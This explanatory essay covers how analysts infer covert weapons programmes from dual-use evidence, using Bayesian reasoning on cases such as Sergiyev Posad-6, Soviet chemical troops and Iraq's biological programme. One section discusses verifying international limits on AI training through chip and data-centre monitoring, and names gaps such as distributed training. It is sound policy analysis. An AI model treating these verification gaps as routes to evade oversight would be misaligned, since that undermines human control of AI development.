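# Inferring covert capability from ambiguous dual-use signals in weapons verification and AI oversight

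## Why the same activity can have innocent and hostile explanations

Governments and international inspectors often have to judge whether someone is hiding a weapon, or the means of making one, from evidence that would look much the same if nothing were wrong. In this field, a capability is covert when its owner hides or misdescribes a means of producing or using something prohibited or threatening. The ambiguity comes mostly from dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses and can often serve attack as well as protection. For example, the same fermenter can be used to make vaccines or grow anthrax. This problem has complicated arms control for about a century, and people who want international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face it with computer chips and data centres.

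Construction at Sergiyev Posad-6, a closed military research centre outside Moscow that worked on biological weapons for the Soviet Union, illustrates the problem. Commercial satellites began to record heavy building work there around May 2022. Euromaidan Press, in *Satellite images show unusual expansion at closed Soviet biolaboratory near Sergiev Posad*, cites Washington Post reporters who saw machines in the images renovating an old laboratory and laying foundations for ten new buildings, four of them with an unusually large amount of air-handling equipment. The expansion covers more than 250,000 square feet and includes underground works and possibly a power plant, according to Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet era bioweapons lab in Russia*. Experts who examined the images recognised features typical of laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens, such as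 the smallpox and Ebola viruses.

At least four explanations fit. The site may house an offensive programme. The US State Department believes that Russia has one, and its April 2024 compliance report cited the institute that runs the site, according to The Geopost's *Inside A Secret, Expanding Russian Lab Site With A Bioweapons Legacy* (2024), a reprint of reporting by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL). The site may instead exist to defend against biological attack, as its commander claims. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, quotes him on the "backbone of the country's biological defense system". The site may do ordinary medical research, for which any country would build the same sealed rooms. And some of the secrecy may have nothing to do with biology, since Moscow classified its military procurement data from 2022, which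 hid the institute's purchases along with everyone else's. Several of these explanations could be true together, because one campus can hold both a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory.

A signal is any observation offered as evidence about a hidden activity, whether or not anyone meant to send it. The RFE/RL report in The Geopost adds several signals to the satellite pictures. In the last three months of 2021, the institute spent more on laboratory equipment than in the previous five years combined. Its scientists had published patents and papers on preparing and spreading pathogens as aerosols, and Dmitry Pruss, a molecular biologist who read them for RFE/RL, saw no civilian need for such work. The aerosol work counts heavily against the medical explanation but much less against the defensive one, because someone who fears an aerosol attack also has reason to study aerosols.

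Specialists disagree about what this shows, or at least about how much to claim. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, told RFE/RL that Russia is "almost certainly" building biological weapons. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, is equally firm and points to intelligence that outsiders cannot see, though he grants that defensive work is hard to tell from illegal offensive work. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the objective of the expansion unclear. On the pictures alone, the Lowy Institute's position is better supported. Leitenberg and Weber rely on the site's history and on secret reporting, and no foreign inspector has ever been inside to check.

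### Four questions that run together

Arguments about suspected facilities usually mix four questions: whether the facility exists, what it is for, how large it is, and what its owner intends to do with it.

Satellite images confirm that the buildings at Sergiyev Posad exist, and the rooftop equipment makes it likely that some contain high-containment laboratories. Washington and Moscow disagree about what the buildings are for. Floor area limits what could happen there, but it doesn't show how much of any agent, if any, the site could produce. Intentions are even harder to determine. A government with a secret weapon may plan to use it first or keep it for retaliation, and a government that wants only vaccines today may want something else under its next leader.

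Evidence that answers one of these questions does not answer the others. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then expanded its secret biological weapons programme. That is a good reason to distrust a successor state's declarations, but it does not help determine what a particular building contains. It is easy to make the mistake of inferring a current stockpile from a bad record, and the standard warning is the case of Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 war.

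In arms control, monitoring means collecting information, and verification means judging from that information whether a party is keeping its obligations. A state can do some monitoring without permission through "national technical means", the satellites and other sensors it uses to observe another state without entering its territory. On-site inspection needs consent and usually starts from a declaration, the list of sites that a party reports under an agreement. An undeclared facility is a site that should be on the list but is missing. Verification can produce a false alarm, which flags an innocent activity, or a miss, which overlooks a prohibited one. With the same evidence, an analyst can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

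### The security dilemma

Even an observer who knew exactly what a state had built could have reason for alarm, because measures meant only for self-protection can still threaten other countries. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the starting point for most later writing on the subject, defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Some protection, such as bars on a house's windows, doesn't threaten the neighbours. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that large also threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Before the First World War, British ministers recognised the threat from Germany's new fleet but often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to others.

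In Jervis's account, how severe the security dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state that only wants to protect itself arms differently from one that plans an attack. The second factor is the one that matters for judging another state's intentions. If the two kinds of state arm differently, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor gives warning because it has to acquire things that a peaceful state would not bother with. Otherwise, both buy the same weapons, and an observer learns very little from the purchase.

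Diplomats between the wars argued at length over whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman, thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that many cases are clear even if the boundary is blurred. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. Fortifications and fixed guns keep an enemy out but cannot occupy his land, and Russia's different railway gauge is defensive in the same way. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery are most useful to an army that has to break through fortifications, one of the few points on which most of the interwar delegations agreed.

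Fewer weapons are clearly offensive or defensive than it first appears. "Criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests," Jervis writes, and his examples show how defences can serve aggression. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister explained that once the western fortifications were up and France could not get in, the countries of Central Europe would think differently about their foreign policies. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft defences covering the battlefield. An analyst can often say that a weapon is more useful for attack than for defence, or the reverse, but can seldom say more than that.

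An observer can sometimes infer more about a state's intentions from how many weapons it builds than from what kind. In January 1939, when Neville Chamberlain was told that Hitler was arming for defence, he replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack it successfully and asked what the further arms were for. His suspicion was correct. At the London naval conference of 1930, a Japanese spokesman had reasoned similarly about the United States. Japan wanted 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States was holding it to 60, so he concluded that the Americans seemed to be keeping open the possibility of attack. Such inferences can be wrong because, as Jervis argues, states underestimate how much they threaten others and so mistake a frightened rival's build-up for an aggressive one.

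### When agreements are possible anyway

Jervis was concerned with attack and defence. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) apply the idea to military and civilian uses and ask how it affects the chances of an arms control agreement. Because almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, they grade technologies on two scales instead of labelling each one dual-use or not.

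Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether the two uses share a development path, how owners deploy the technology, and how quickly a civilian asset converts into a military one. Distinguishability determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely and deeply a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy, and it determines how much that monitoring reveals about things the agreement doesn't cover. An inspector in a uranium enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector in a drone factory may learn a great deal about forces and products outside the agreement. Together, the two scales give four predictions.

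| Military and civilian use | Spread of the technology | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Few obstacles to agreement | Long-range rockets after 1970: US–Soviet limits on missiles |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Agreement needs intrusive inspection, which states can tolerate | Nuclear technology: the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Agreement possible if monitoring keeps its distance or inspections stay restricted | Warships: the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty |
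| Hard to tell apart | Wide | A "dead zone": too little monitoring to catch cheats, or too much to accept | Space technology after 1970: failed talks on anti-satellite weapons |

Rockets are the most instructive case because their civilian and military uses became easier to tell apart. In 1962 American intelligence had identified the major facilities of the Soviet space programme but could not separate them from the missile force, since both used the same boosters and launch sites. So in the 1964 talks on a missile freeze, Washington asked to inspect both, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By 1971 the United States could distinguish the two. Space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites, while military missiles had moved into hardened silos. Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Some scholars credit better satellites. Vaynman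 and Volpe reply that the 1971 American estimate relied on differences in the rockets and their launch facilities, which is fairly strong evidence for their reading.

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the anti-satellite talks of the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans knew they did not intend to use the Shuttle as a weapon, but they could not devise a way to prove it.

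Across 29 cases, drawn from 24 technologies, Vaynman and Volpe score 23 as strong support for their theory, one as moderate, five as neutral and none as contrary. They wrote the categories and did the scoring, so the tally is better taken as an organised reading of history than as an independent test. They also give chemical technology and biological technology since 1953 the same ratings (hard to distinguish, narrow military use, wide civilian use), yet they place chemistry among the cases where inspection is feasible and biology in the dead zone. The ratings alone do not explain this difference, although it matches the outcomes, since the chemical weapons treaty has an intrusive inspection regime and the biological one has no verification protocol.

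### What a single signal is worth

Jervis remarks that a state's seizure or development of transport facilities alarms others more when these have no commercial value, since then only military reasons remain. Probability theory turns that remark into arithmetic. Bayes' rule, the theorem on how evidence should change a probability, takes this form when probabilities are written as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

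The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the signal is observed, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Analysts call a signal diagnostic when its ratio is far from 1, because it helps distinguish the two hypotheses. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

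Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 5% chance that a plant hides weapons work, which is odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. She then learns that the plant has a guarded fence. If 90% of guilty plants and 60% of innocent plants have one (the numbers are invented), the fence multiplies the odds by 90/60 = 1.5. The odds become 0.079, and the probability rises to 0.079 / 1.079, or about 7%. A signal found at 80% of guilty plants and only 4% of innocent ones would instead multiply the odds by 20, to 1.05, and raise the probability to about 51%.

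Suppose 50 of 1,000 plants are guilty. The fence appears at 45 of the guilty plants and 570 of the 950 innocent ones, so about 7% of fenced plants (45 of 615) are guilty. The rarer signal appears at 40 guilty plants and 38 innocent ones, so about 51% of the plants with that signal (40 of 78) are guilty.

Nine in ten guilty plants have a fence, but the fence is nearly worthless as evidence because innocent plants often have one too. An analyst who calls an observation "consistent with" a weapons programme reports only how likely the observation is if the programme exists, and leaves out how likely it is if the programme doesn't. A signal twenty times likelier under guilt than under innocence is much better evidence, but it still leaves an inspector who started with a 5% probability of guilt at only about 50%. That starting probability usually comes from a base rate, which is how often the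 suspected activity occurs among comparable states, sites or purchases.

A likelihood ratio also depends on which two hypotheses it compares. The Kyiv Independent cites an expert who called the layout at Sergiyev Posad "consistent with lab design". The air-handling equipment is excellent evidence against a subcontractor's website's claim that the project was a "business center". But its likelihood ratio between an offensive laboratory and a defensive one must be close to 1, because both have to contain the same viruses. The aerosol patents are more informative, though mainly as evidence against the medical explanation. Using Bayes' rule to judge how suspicious the site is therefore requires naming the rival explanation.

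### AI chips and what governments might verify

Most of the worked examples in this field come from weapons, but the newest application concerns AI chips, the processors that carry out the many calculations AI models require, and data centres, the buildings that house many of these chips with power, cooling and network connections. "Compute" usually means the processing capacity used for training, which produces or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

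Some researchers want states to agree on limits to large training runs, because training produces new and possibly dangerous capabilities. Each party would need some assurance that the others were not training in secret. Without it, the security dilemma would give each party a reason to keep training too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for checks that chips are not used for prohibited activities. Switching the chips off would make checking easy, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that this would be very costly, since AI systems may be creating a great deal of economic value or supporting critical services. A verifier therefore has to find the chips, which is already hard, and then distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training on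 hardware that can do both.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their "dead zone", where military systems look like civilian ones and the technology is so widely used that no state wants inspectors near it. They expect any sign of a system's military use to be buried in its code. They suggest that governments may do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities, though they accept that governments could then respond only after the damage is done. Their forecast is about software, however, and the compute proposals try to get round the problem by monitoring hardware, which takes up space and draws power. This helps establish whether the hardware exists and how much of it there is.

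It is hard to tell from outside whether a data centre is training AI models or running them (inference). The draft *International Agreement* says that external measurements of power draw, heat and network traffic should yield "some clues" about what a data centre is doing. It would also let the treaty body restrict the speed of chips and of the links between them, to make training easier to distinguish from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses exempting data centres whose chips are too few or of the wrong type for a large training run. But progress in distributed training, which uses separate clusters for a single run, may make even small sites useful, and some chips now sold for inference are capable enough that training cannot be ruled out.

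## What protective equipment and defensive research reveal

An army may have gas masks because it plans to use poison gas, because it fears an enemy will, or because it issues them routinely, as many armies have since the First World War. Protective suits, antidotes and vaccinations have the same three possible explanations. These protections are evidence of a planned attack only to the extent that armies planning one are more likely than others to have them.

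### From masks to vaccines

Gas masks are close to worthless as evidence of covert capability. Meselson and Robinson (1980), in *Chemical Warfare and Chemical Disarmament*, call physical protection the first line of defence. They write that a well-fitted mask cuts the concentration of agent in the air a soldier breathes by a factor of at least 100,000, and that soldiers also need some of the same protection against radioactive fallout. Almost every modern army has masks, but armies used gas in only a few of the roughly 200 wars fought since 1918, according to Meselson (1990) in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*. A mask is thus about equally probable under all three explanations, so its likelihood ratio is very near 1.

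The Soviet protective suits of the 1970s were rubberised and trapped body heat, so soldiers could wear them for about four hours at 60°F (16°C) and for less than half an hour above 70°F (21°C). An army that was only following habit might not bother with such suits, so their use suggests that commanders take contamination seriously. It doesn't show whose weapons the commanders expect to cause the contamination. By 1980 all US Army forces in Europe had suits too.

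The main antidote to nerve agents is atropine, which is also an ordinary hospital drug. As Meselson and Robinson note, American and Soviet soldiers carried injectors filled with the same three-drug mixture, so an analyst could not infer either side's plans from the contents. Some defenders also take pills shortly before they expect to be exposed, as American troops did in the 1991 Gulf War because they expected Iraqi gas. These pills look more suspicious than the injectors because the attacker knows when exposure will come.

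Decontamination units have even more innocent uses. CIA's *Soviet Offensive Chemical Warfare Capabilities* (1970) warned that decontamination vehicles may be present wherever people handle dangerous chemicals, such as missile fuel. The units that wash off chemical agents also wash off fallout, which every army preparing for nuclear war in Europe needed to do.

Vaccination can be more informative. A vaccine protects against one disease, and soldiers need it well before they are exposed. If a government vaccinates its army against a disease that doesn't occur naturally and that no known enemy has turned into a weapon, the vaccination needs an explanation. Even this can mislead. From December 2002 the United States vaccinated hundreds of thousands of service members against smallpox, which had disappeared as a natural disease in the 1970s. The government feared that Iraq or terrorists might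 have the virus. An Iraqi analyst who concluded from the campaign that the United States had a smallpox weapon would have been wrong.

### Details that change the ratio

Who gets protective equipment, and when, can be better evidence of a planned attack than the equipment itself. Fear of being attacked is a poor explanation for protection against an agent that no known enemy holds, or for a sudden issue of suits when nothing has changed on the other side. It also poorly explains giving suits only to the units that would lead an attack, because a commander who feared gas would want to protect his airfields and depots too. Suppose that 30% of armies preparing a gas attack would give new suits only to their assault units, and that 2% of armies that only feared one would do the same (the numbers are invented). That pattern would have a likelihood ratio of 15, while the ratio for owning suits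 at all would stay near 1.

The size of a stockpile matters if it exceeds anything a defender could use, but a defender can use a great deal. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chemical Warfare Developments* (1987) estimated that Soviet central depots would have to hold between 499,000 and 656,000 tonnes of decontaminant, protective gear, smoke material and similar supplies for 68 days of war. A single tank or motorised rifle division would use about 23 tonnes of decontaminant a day. The analysts had only low to moderate confidence in their assumptions, but a depot network built on that scale would look alarming from above even if it held no chemical agent.

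### The Soviet chemical troops

The longest dispute about protective equipment concerned the Soviet army's chemical troops. In the 1973 Middle East war, Egypt's Soviet-supplied tanks and personnel carriers turned out to have air filters for their crews. Biddle, in *Restocking the Chemical Arsenal*, names this discovery as one of two events that revived American interest in chemical weapons. It should have surprised nobody, because NATO had been able to see the Soviet army's close attention to protection since the 1950s, partly from Soviet military journals, and Israel had captured similar equipment in 1967. The Israelis found no chemical munitions in either war.

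Some Americans nevertheless concluded that Moscow was preparing to use gas. The Association of the United States Army, in *Poison Gas Outlawed* (1976), treated the Soviet Union's nearly 80,000 chemical troops as a sign of how serious it was about using gas. Time's *Poisoning the Battlefield* contrasted the Soviet army's suits, sealed vehicles and training ranges with America's roughly 2,000 specialists.

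CIA's *Indications and Warning of Soviet Intentions To Use Chemical Weapons* (1978), an interagency memorandum, shows that US intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would start chemical warfare before a war had turned nuclear. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the intelligence staffs of the navy and air force saw a "strong possibility" of it. Army intelligence thought it likely, and called the large number of people and amount of equipment with protective functions "clear evidence" of Soviet intentions, especially as NATO posed no sizable chemical threat. Yet the memorandum concludes that protective preparations, which the Soviets would make in any case, tend to make their intentions harder to judge.

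The army's reasoning depended on the claim that Soviet soldiers had no enemy gas to fear. The United States had about 30,000 tons of agent when it began to dispose of old stock in 1969, and kept most of it. Classified Warsaw Pact papers described NATO chemical strikes that could paralyse up to 60% of the forces in the affected area. American officers knew their government was reluctant to use gas, but Soviet planners did not have to believe it.

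Amoretta Hoeber and Joseph Douglass, two American defence analysts, made a more careful argument in the journal *International Security*. The CIA's director, Turner, took it seriously enough to ask his staff in *Chemical Warfare Capability* (1978) whether they agreed with its facts. Hoeber and Douglass counted 70,000 to 100,000 full-time Soviet chemical personnel, against at most 2,000 Americans. They also argued that if NATO could hardly reply in kind, the Soviet Union would get much more out of its protective suits by attacking than by defending. The suits exhaust their wearers, and a defender has to be ready to put them on at any moment. An attacker knows where and when the gas will fall, so his troops need to wear suits only at those times and can then exploit the result.

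This shows that the equipment would help an attacker, which was not in dispute, but not that a defender would have bought less of it. Hoeber and Douglass themselves mention that Russia suffered almost as many gas casualties in the First World War as all other countries combined, which is reason enough for an army to buy more protection than it expects to need.

Meselson and Robinson accepted that the Soviet Union probably had considerable stocks of gas, but they attributed the difference in troop numbers to how the two armies were organised. The Soviet army put its nuclear, biological and chemical defence specialists into a separate career branch. The US Army spread the work among ordinary soldiers, so that a company of 100 to 130 men had a defence team of 15 or more, most of whom also had other jobs. Comparing 80,000 Soviet troops with 2,000 American ones therefore left out most of the Americans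 who did this work. West Germany, which had permanently renounced chemical weapons, organised its specialists much as the Soviet Union did. The timing of any Soviet buildup wasn't clear evidence of plans to attack either. If Soviet supplies had grown in the late 1960s, as some reports claimed, Moscow would have made the decision during the last peak of American chemical weapons purchases.

Both sides had little evidence for their arguments. GAO's *Chemical Warfare* (1983), a review by the US Congress's auditors, found that most arguments about chemical warfare had no empirical basis.

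Better evidence was classified. The CIA's *Soviet Doctrine for Offensive Chemical Warfare Against NATO* (1984) reviewed all the classified Warsaw Pact military writings the agency had from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s. Until about 1975, Soviet officers routinely practised massed chemical strikes in their academies and war games. After that, the practice of chemical attack "virtually disappeared" from the record, although the CIA kept getting the same kinds of documents and could still follow nuclear planning in them. Protective work continued over the same years and in some areas expanded. If the chemical troops had existed mainly to support attack, they should have declined when attack practice did.

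The CIA estimated that there were about 45,000 Soviet chemical troops, and found that their main tasks included locating nuclear explosions, monitoring contamination and cleaning equipment. It concluded that Moscow would need them for nuclear war even if both alliances gave up chemical weapons, and added that the press had often misunderstood them. Ordinary Soviet soldiers were less well prepared than the public debate assumed. CIA (1977) had circulated an article from a secret Soviet military journal whose author complained about the troops' protective training and equipment.

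The Soviet Union had a large offensive arsenal and kept developing new agents, but outsiders badly overestimated the arsenal's size. Meselson and Robinson had warned that published estimates relied more on what the Soviet army was assumed to need than on solid evidence. In January 1984 a British defence minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union had over 300,000 tonnes of agent (Hansard 1984). Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile* reports that Moscow responded to such figures in December 1987 by saying it had no more than 50,000 tons. The British government did not believe this, and another minister put the stock several times higher (Hansard 1989). Russia later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 40,000 tonnes, according to GlobalSecurity's *Chemical Troops*.

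| Date | Source of the figure | Soviet or Russian chemical agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | CIA, from the roof area of suspected stores | Best estimate 15,800–21,900 tons; maximum 37,000–48,000 |
| 1984 | British government | Over 300,000 tonnes |
| 1987 | Western estimates that Moscow rejected | 250,000–700,000 tons |
| 1987 | Soviet government | No more than 50,000 tons |
| 1989 | British government | Several times 50,000 tonnes |
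| After 1997 | Russian treaty declaration | About 40,000 tonnes |

The 1984 British figure was more than seven times the amount Russia declared. Washington judged the declaration incomplete, and the 2018 Salisbury poisonings with a Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, strengthened that suspicion. But hidden research agents would not explain a gap of 260,000 tonnes, and nobody has found a trace of a stock that size. The CIA's 1970 maximum came closest, though partly by luck, since the analysts had no direct evidence of what was inside the sheds.

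### What the absence of protection shows

Hoeber and Douglass's argument is stronger in reverse, because finding no protective equipment is more informative than finding some. An army that gasses an enemy position and then wants to advance through it has to protect its own soldiers, so protection is close to a necessary condition for using gas on a large scale.

Suppose 95% of armies planning such an attack have good protection, and 60% of other armies have it too (again, the numbers are invented). Finding protection multiplies the odds of a planned attack by 95/60, or about 1.6. Finding that an army lacks it multiplies the odds by 5/40, or one eighth. An analyst who began with an estimate of 5% would raise it to about 8% in the first case and lower it to below 1% in the second.

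A Soviet analyst could have applied this to the United States in 1978, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff described American forces as "not prepared" to operate in a chemical environment. The analyst would have been right to infer that Washington was not about to start a chemical war, but wrong to infer that it had no chemical weapons, because it still held many thousands of tons of agent. A lack of protection is evidence against a plan to use gas on the battlefield, but it is much weaker evidence against possession.

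An attacker who strikes from far away, or who gasses villagers who have no masks, needs very little protection, so a lack of protective equipment does not rule out an offensive capability. The absence is also evidence only if the observer could rely on seeing the equipment if it existed. The CIA had better sources than most analysts do when, in 1984, it inferred a change in Soviet doctrine from the absence of records of offensive training. It considered whether Moscow was hiding the training, and decided that no army could conceal preparations at every level of command for nearly a decade from sources that still revealed its nuclear plans.

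### Atropine and suits in Iraq

Many analysts repeated the mistake when they interpreted Iraq's protective equipment. In November 2002 Judith Miller of *The New York Times* reported that Iraq had ordered about a million doses of atropine, along with injectors, mostly from Turkish suppliers. American officials told her this was far more than hospitals would need. They suspected Iraq meant to protect its soldiers from its own nerve gas.

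The order was too large for hospitals, but armies also use atropine. American soldiers who faced a chemical threat normally carried three injectors each. By that standard, Iraq's forces, which outside estimates put at about 390,000, would have needed nearly 1.2 million. The quantity was about what an army of that size would order if it feared a chemical attack. The report of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war, quotes a British assessment that nonetheless listed the issue of atropine injectors to Iraqi troops alongside the claim that Iraq's military had planned to use chemical weapons.

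In March 2003, US Marines captured a hospital in Nasiriyah that Iraqi fighters had been using as a base and found more than 3,000 chemical protection suits, along with masks. British troops found more suits elsewhere in the south. Geoff Hoon, the British defence secretary, said such finds showed that Iraqi troops were ready for the use of chemical weapons. The invading armies did not intend to use chemical weapons, so the suits seemed to make sense only as protection against Iraq's own.

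This was the same argument that US Army intelligence had made in 1978, and it failed for the same reason. After the invasion, the commander of Iraq's chemical corps told the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched for weapons, that his job had been to make sure the army could handle a chemical attack by the coalition (*Chemical Warfare and the Defense of Baghdad*). Iraq also bordered Iran, against which it had used gas in a long war. One piece of evidence against the argument was available before the invasion. In February 2003, a serving Iraqi officer reported that the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, had the usual protective clothing and had stepped up its conventional training, but had not increased its chemical and biological training.

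The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq's capability to make and use chemical weapons had essentially ended in 1991. Its searchers recovered 53 chemical munitions, and its *Detailed Preliminary Assessment of Chemical Weapons Findings* describes all of them as apparent leftovers from before the 1991 war. They found no plan to use gas in defence of Baghdad, though they could not reach some of the key commanders. But many Iraqi generals had believed that a secret plan existed, so a captured general might have sincerely told his interrogators that the protective suits were for the day Saddam used gas.

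### American biodefence projects in 2001

American officials had recently had to explain suspicious defensive work of their own. In September 2001, Miller and two colleagues, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, revealed in *The New York Times* that US agencies had been pursuing three secret biological projects. In Clear Vision, the CIA had contractors build and test copies of a small Soviet germ bomb because it worried that other states might acquire the design. In Bacchus, a Pentagon team built a small production plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same undetected. The plant made only harmless microbes, and the purchases attracted no attention. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

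To critics, a bomb, a concealed factory and a germ that might defeat a vaccine looked like the parts of an offensive programme. They also had a legal objection, because the Biological Weapons Convention lets states keep germs in types and quantities they can justify for protection but makes no such exception for weapons designed to deliver them. Lawyers in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether Clear Vision broke the treaty on this point. The United States had also left the projects out of its annual biodefence declarations to other treaty members, and it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections only weeks before the story appeared. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2003, Mark Wheelis and Malcolm Dando asked whether it had rejected the agreement to hide work of this kind.

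Officials replied that all three projects were defensive and legal. They argued that the bombs never held live agent and lacked parts that a working weapon would need, and that designing a vaccine or detector requires knowledge of the threat. This argument is reasonable, and no evidence of an American plan to use germ weapons has emerged since. But it depends heavily on claims that outsiders could not check, especially that the work stayed small and that no production or military training followed.

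Building copies of an enemy's bomb is also far stronger evidence than owning masks, because very few states with biodefence programmes do it. The likelihood ratio is lower only when the state is compared with other rich, worried states that can afford to test every threat they imagine. Leaving aside what each knew of the other country's past, a Russian analyst who read the newspaper in September 2001 had about as much reason to suspect the work in Nevada as Western analysts now have to suspect the new laboratories at Sergiyev Posad-6.

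## Telling a weapons plant from a civilian one

A factory gives an observer more to measure than a gas mask does. It takes in materials, needs machines of a certain size and quality, costs money and turns out a product, and its owner usually says what it is for. An analyst can work out what the factory should look like if the owner is telling the truth, then compare that with what is there. *A New Approach to Uncovering WMD Programs* (2003), an item in the US National Security Agency's internal newsletter, SIDtoday, describes a plan to do this with computer models. Agency analysts, working with engineers from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, would model harmless drug production from start to finish, then look for features that set a weapons programme apart from it. They planned to test this on a suspected Iranian site.

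The comparison can also be done on paper:

1. Write down the claimed purpose in enough detail to yield numbers. "Animal feed" is too vague, but a number of tonnes a year for a given number of chickens is enough.
2. Work out what that purpose would need: how much raw material and of what grade, which machines, what layout and security, how much money, and how much product should come out.
3. Compare this with what satellites, customs records, suppliers and visitors report.
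4. Do the same for the weapons hypothesis, since a weapons plant has requirements too.
5. List the special assumptions each hypothesis needs to explain its mismatches, and prefer the one that needs fewer.

Step 4 is the easiest to skip. A poor fit with the claimed purpose doesn't show that a site is a weapons plant, because many civilian factories are oversized, badly designed or closed to visitors. The evidence also has to fit a weapons plant better than a civilian one.

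A special assumption is something a hypothesis does not predict but needs in order to fit the evidence, such as a clerical error or a lost file. Each one lowers the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Suppose the innocent explanation needs two unrelated accidents to account for two oddities, and each accident has a one in ten chance. The probability of the evidence under that explanation is then at most one in a hundred. If a single accident would explain both oddities, the limit is one in ten. In real cases, much of the argument is about how many oddities one assumption can explain.

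### Iraq's growth medium

The method worked best in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, and created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check. Iraq maintained that it had never had a biological weapons programme, only ten people doing basic military research. In autumn 1994, according to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance, an account of all the biological supplies Iraq had acquired and what had become of them.

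The account did not balance for growth medium, the nutrient material on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use it to identify infections, and Iraq said it had bought the medium for them. UNSCOM checked this claim. By Iraq's own declarations, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year in total. But a state purchasing office had imported nearly 39,000 kg in 1988 alone, enough for about 195 years, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (April 1995). The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years, so the hospitals could have used at most about 1,000 kg before the guarantee ran out.

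Iraq replied that the order had been a one-off mistake. A mistake on that scale is improbable but not absurd, and it could also explain the packaging. Hospitals normally get medium in packs of up to 1 kg because it spoils quickly once opened, while Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. A clerk who ordered from an industrial catalogue might have got both the quantity and the packaging wrong. But the same mistake would not explain why the office had bought only a few types of medium, which suited anthrax and botulinum production, and had left out the types hospitals use most. It also would not explain further large purchases in 1989 and 1990. And the health ministry had gone on buying small quantities through its usual channel, including kilograms of two media only months after the other office had imported over two tons of them.

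Iraq's explanation of where the medium had gone required still more assumptions. UNSCOM accounted for about 22 tons that were still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tons to hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it and the records after the war. For this to be true, none could have gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody could have tried to replace the losses from the remaining stock. Iraq produced delivery papers but later admitted it had "recreated" them.

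The weapons hypothesis required none of this, because a programme to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin would buy a few suitable types of growth medium in bulk, in large drums, through an office outside the health ministry. It would also have trouble explaining what it had used.

Iraq's small civilian demand made the comparison unusually easy. If its vaccine and food industries had used thousands of tons of such material a year, the 17 missing tons might have been mistaken for a bookkeeping error.

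### Al Hakam

UNSCOM also needed to know where Iraq could have used the medium. It suspected Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq described as a factory for single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. At first the claim looked credible. According to the Middle East Policy Council, the Iraqis presented a professionally made chicken feed supplement and bacterial insecticide as proof. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* reports that after the war Iraq had switched the plant to civilian projects that used the same equipment, chosen as a cover for the earlier work, so an inspector who judged the plant only by its current output would have accepted it as civilian.

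UNSCOM therefore asked what the plant's designers had intended. Making feed protein involves nothing infectious, yet Iraq had installed fine filters for the air leaving the animal house as well as the air entering it. A supplier told the commission that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when the inspectors asked for that building's ventilation plan, it said it had lost the page. Iraq called Al Hakam one of the largest plants of its kind in the world but could not produce any public announcement of it. No foreign contractor had visited. Iraq had given a false destination on the paperwork for one of the plant's fermenters.

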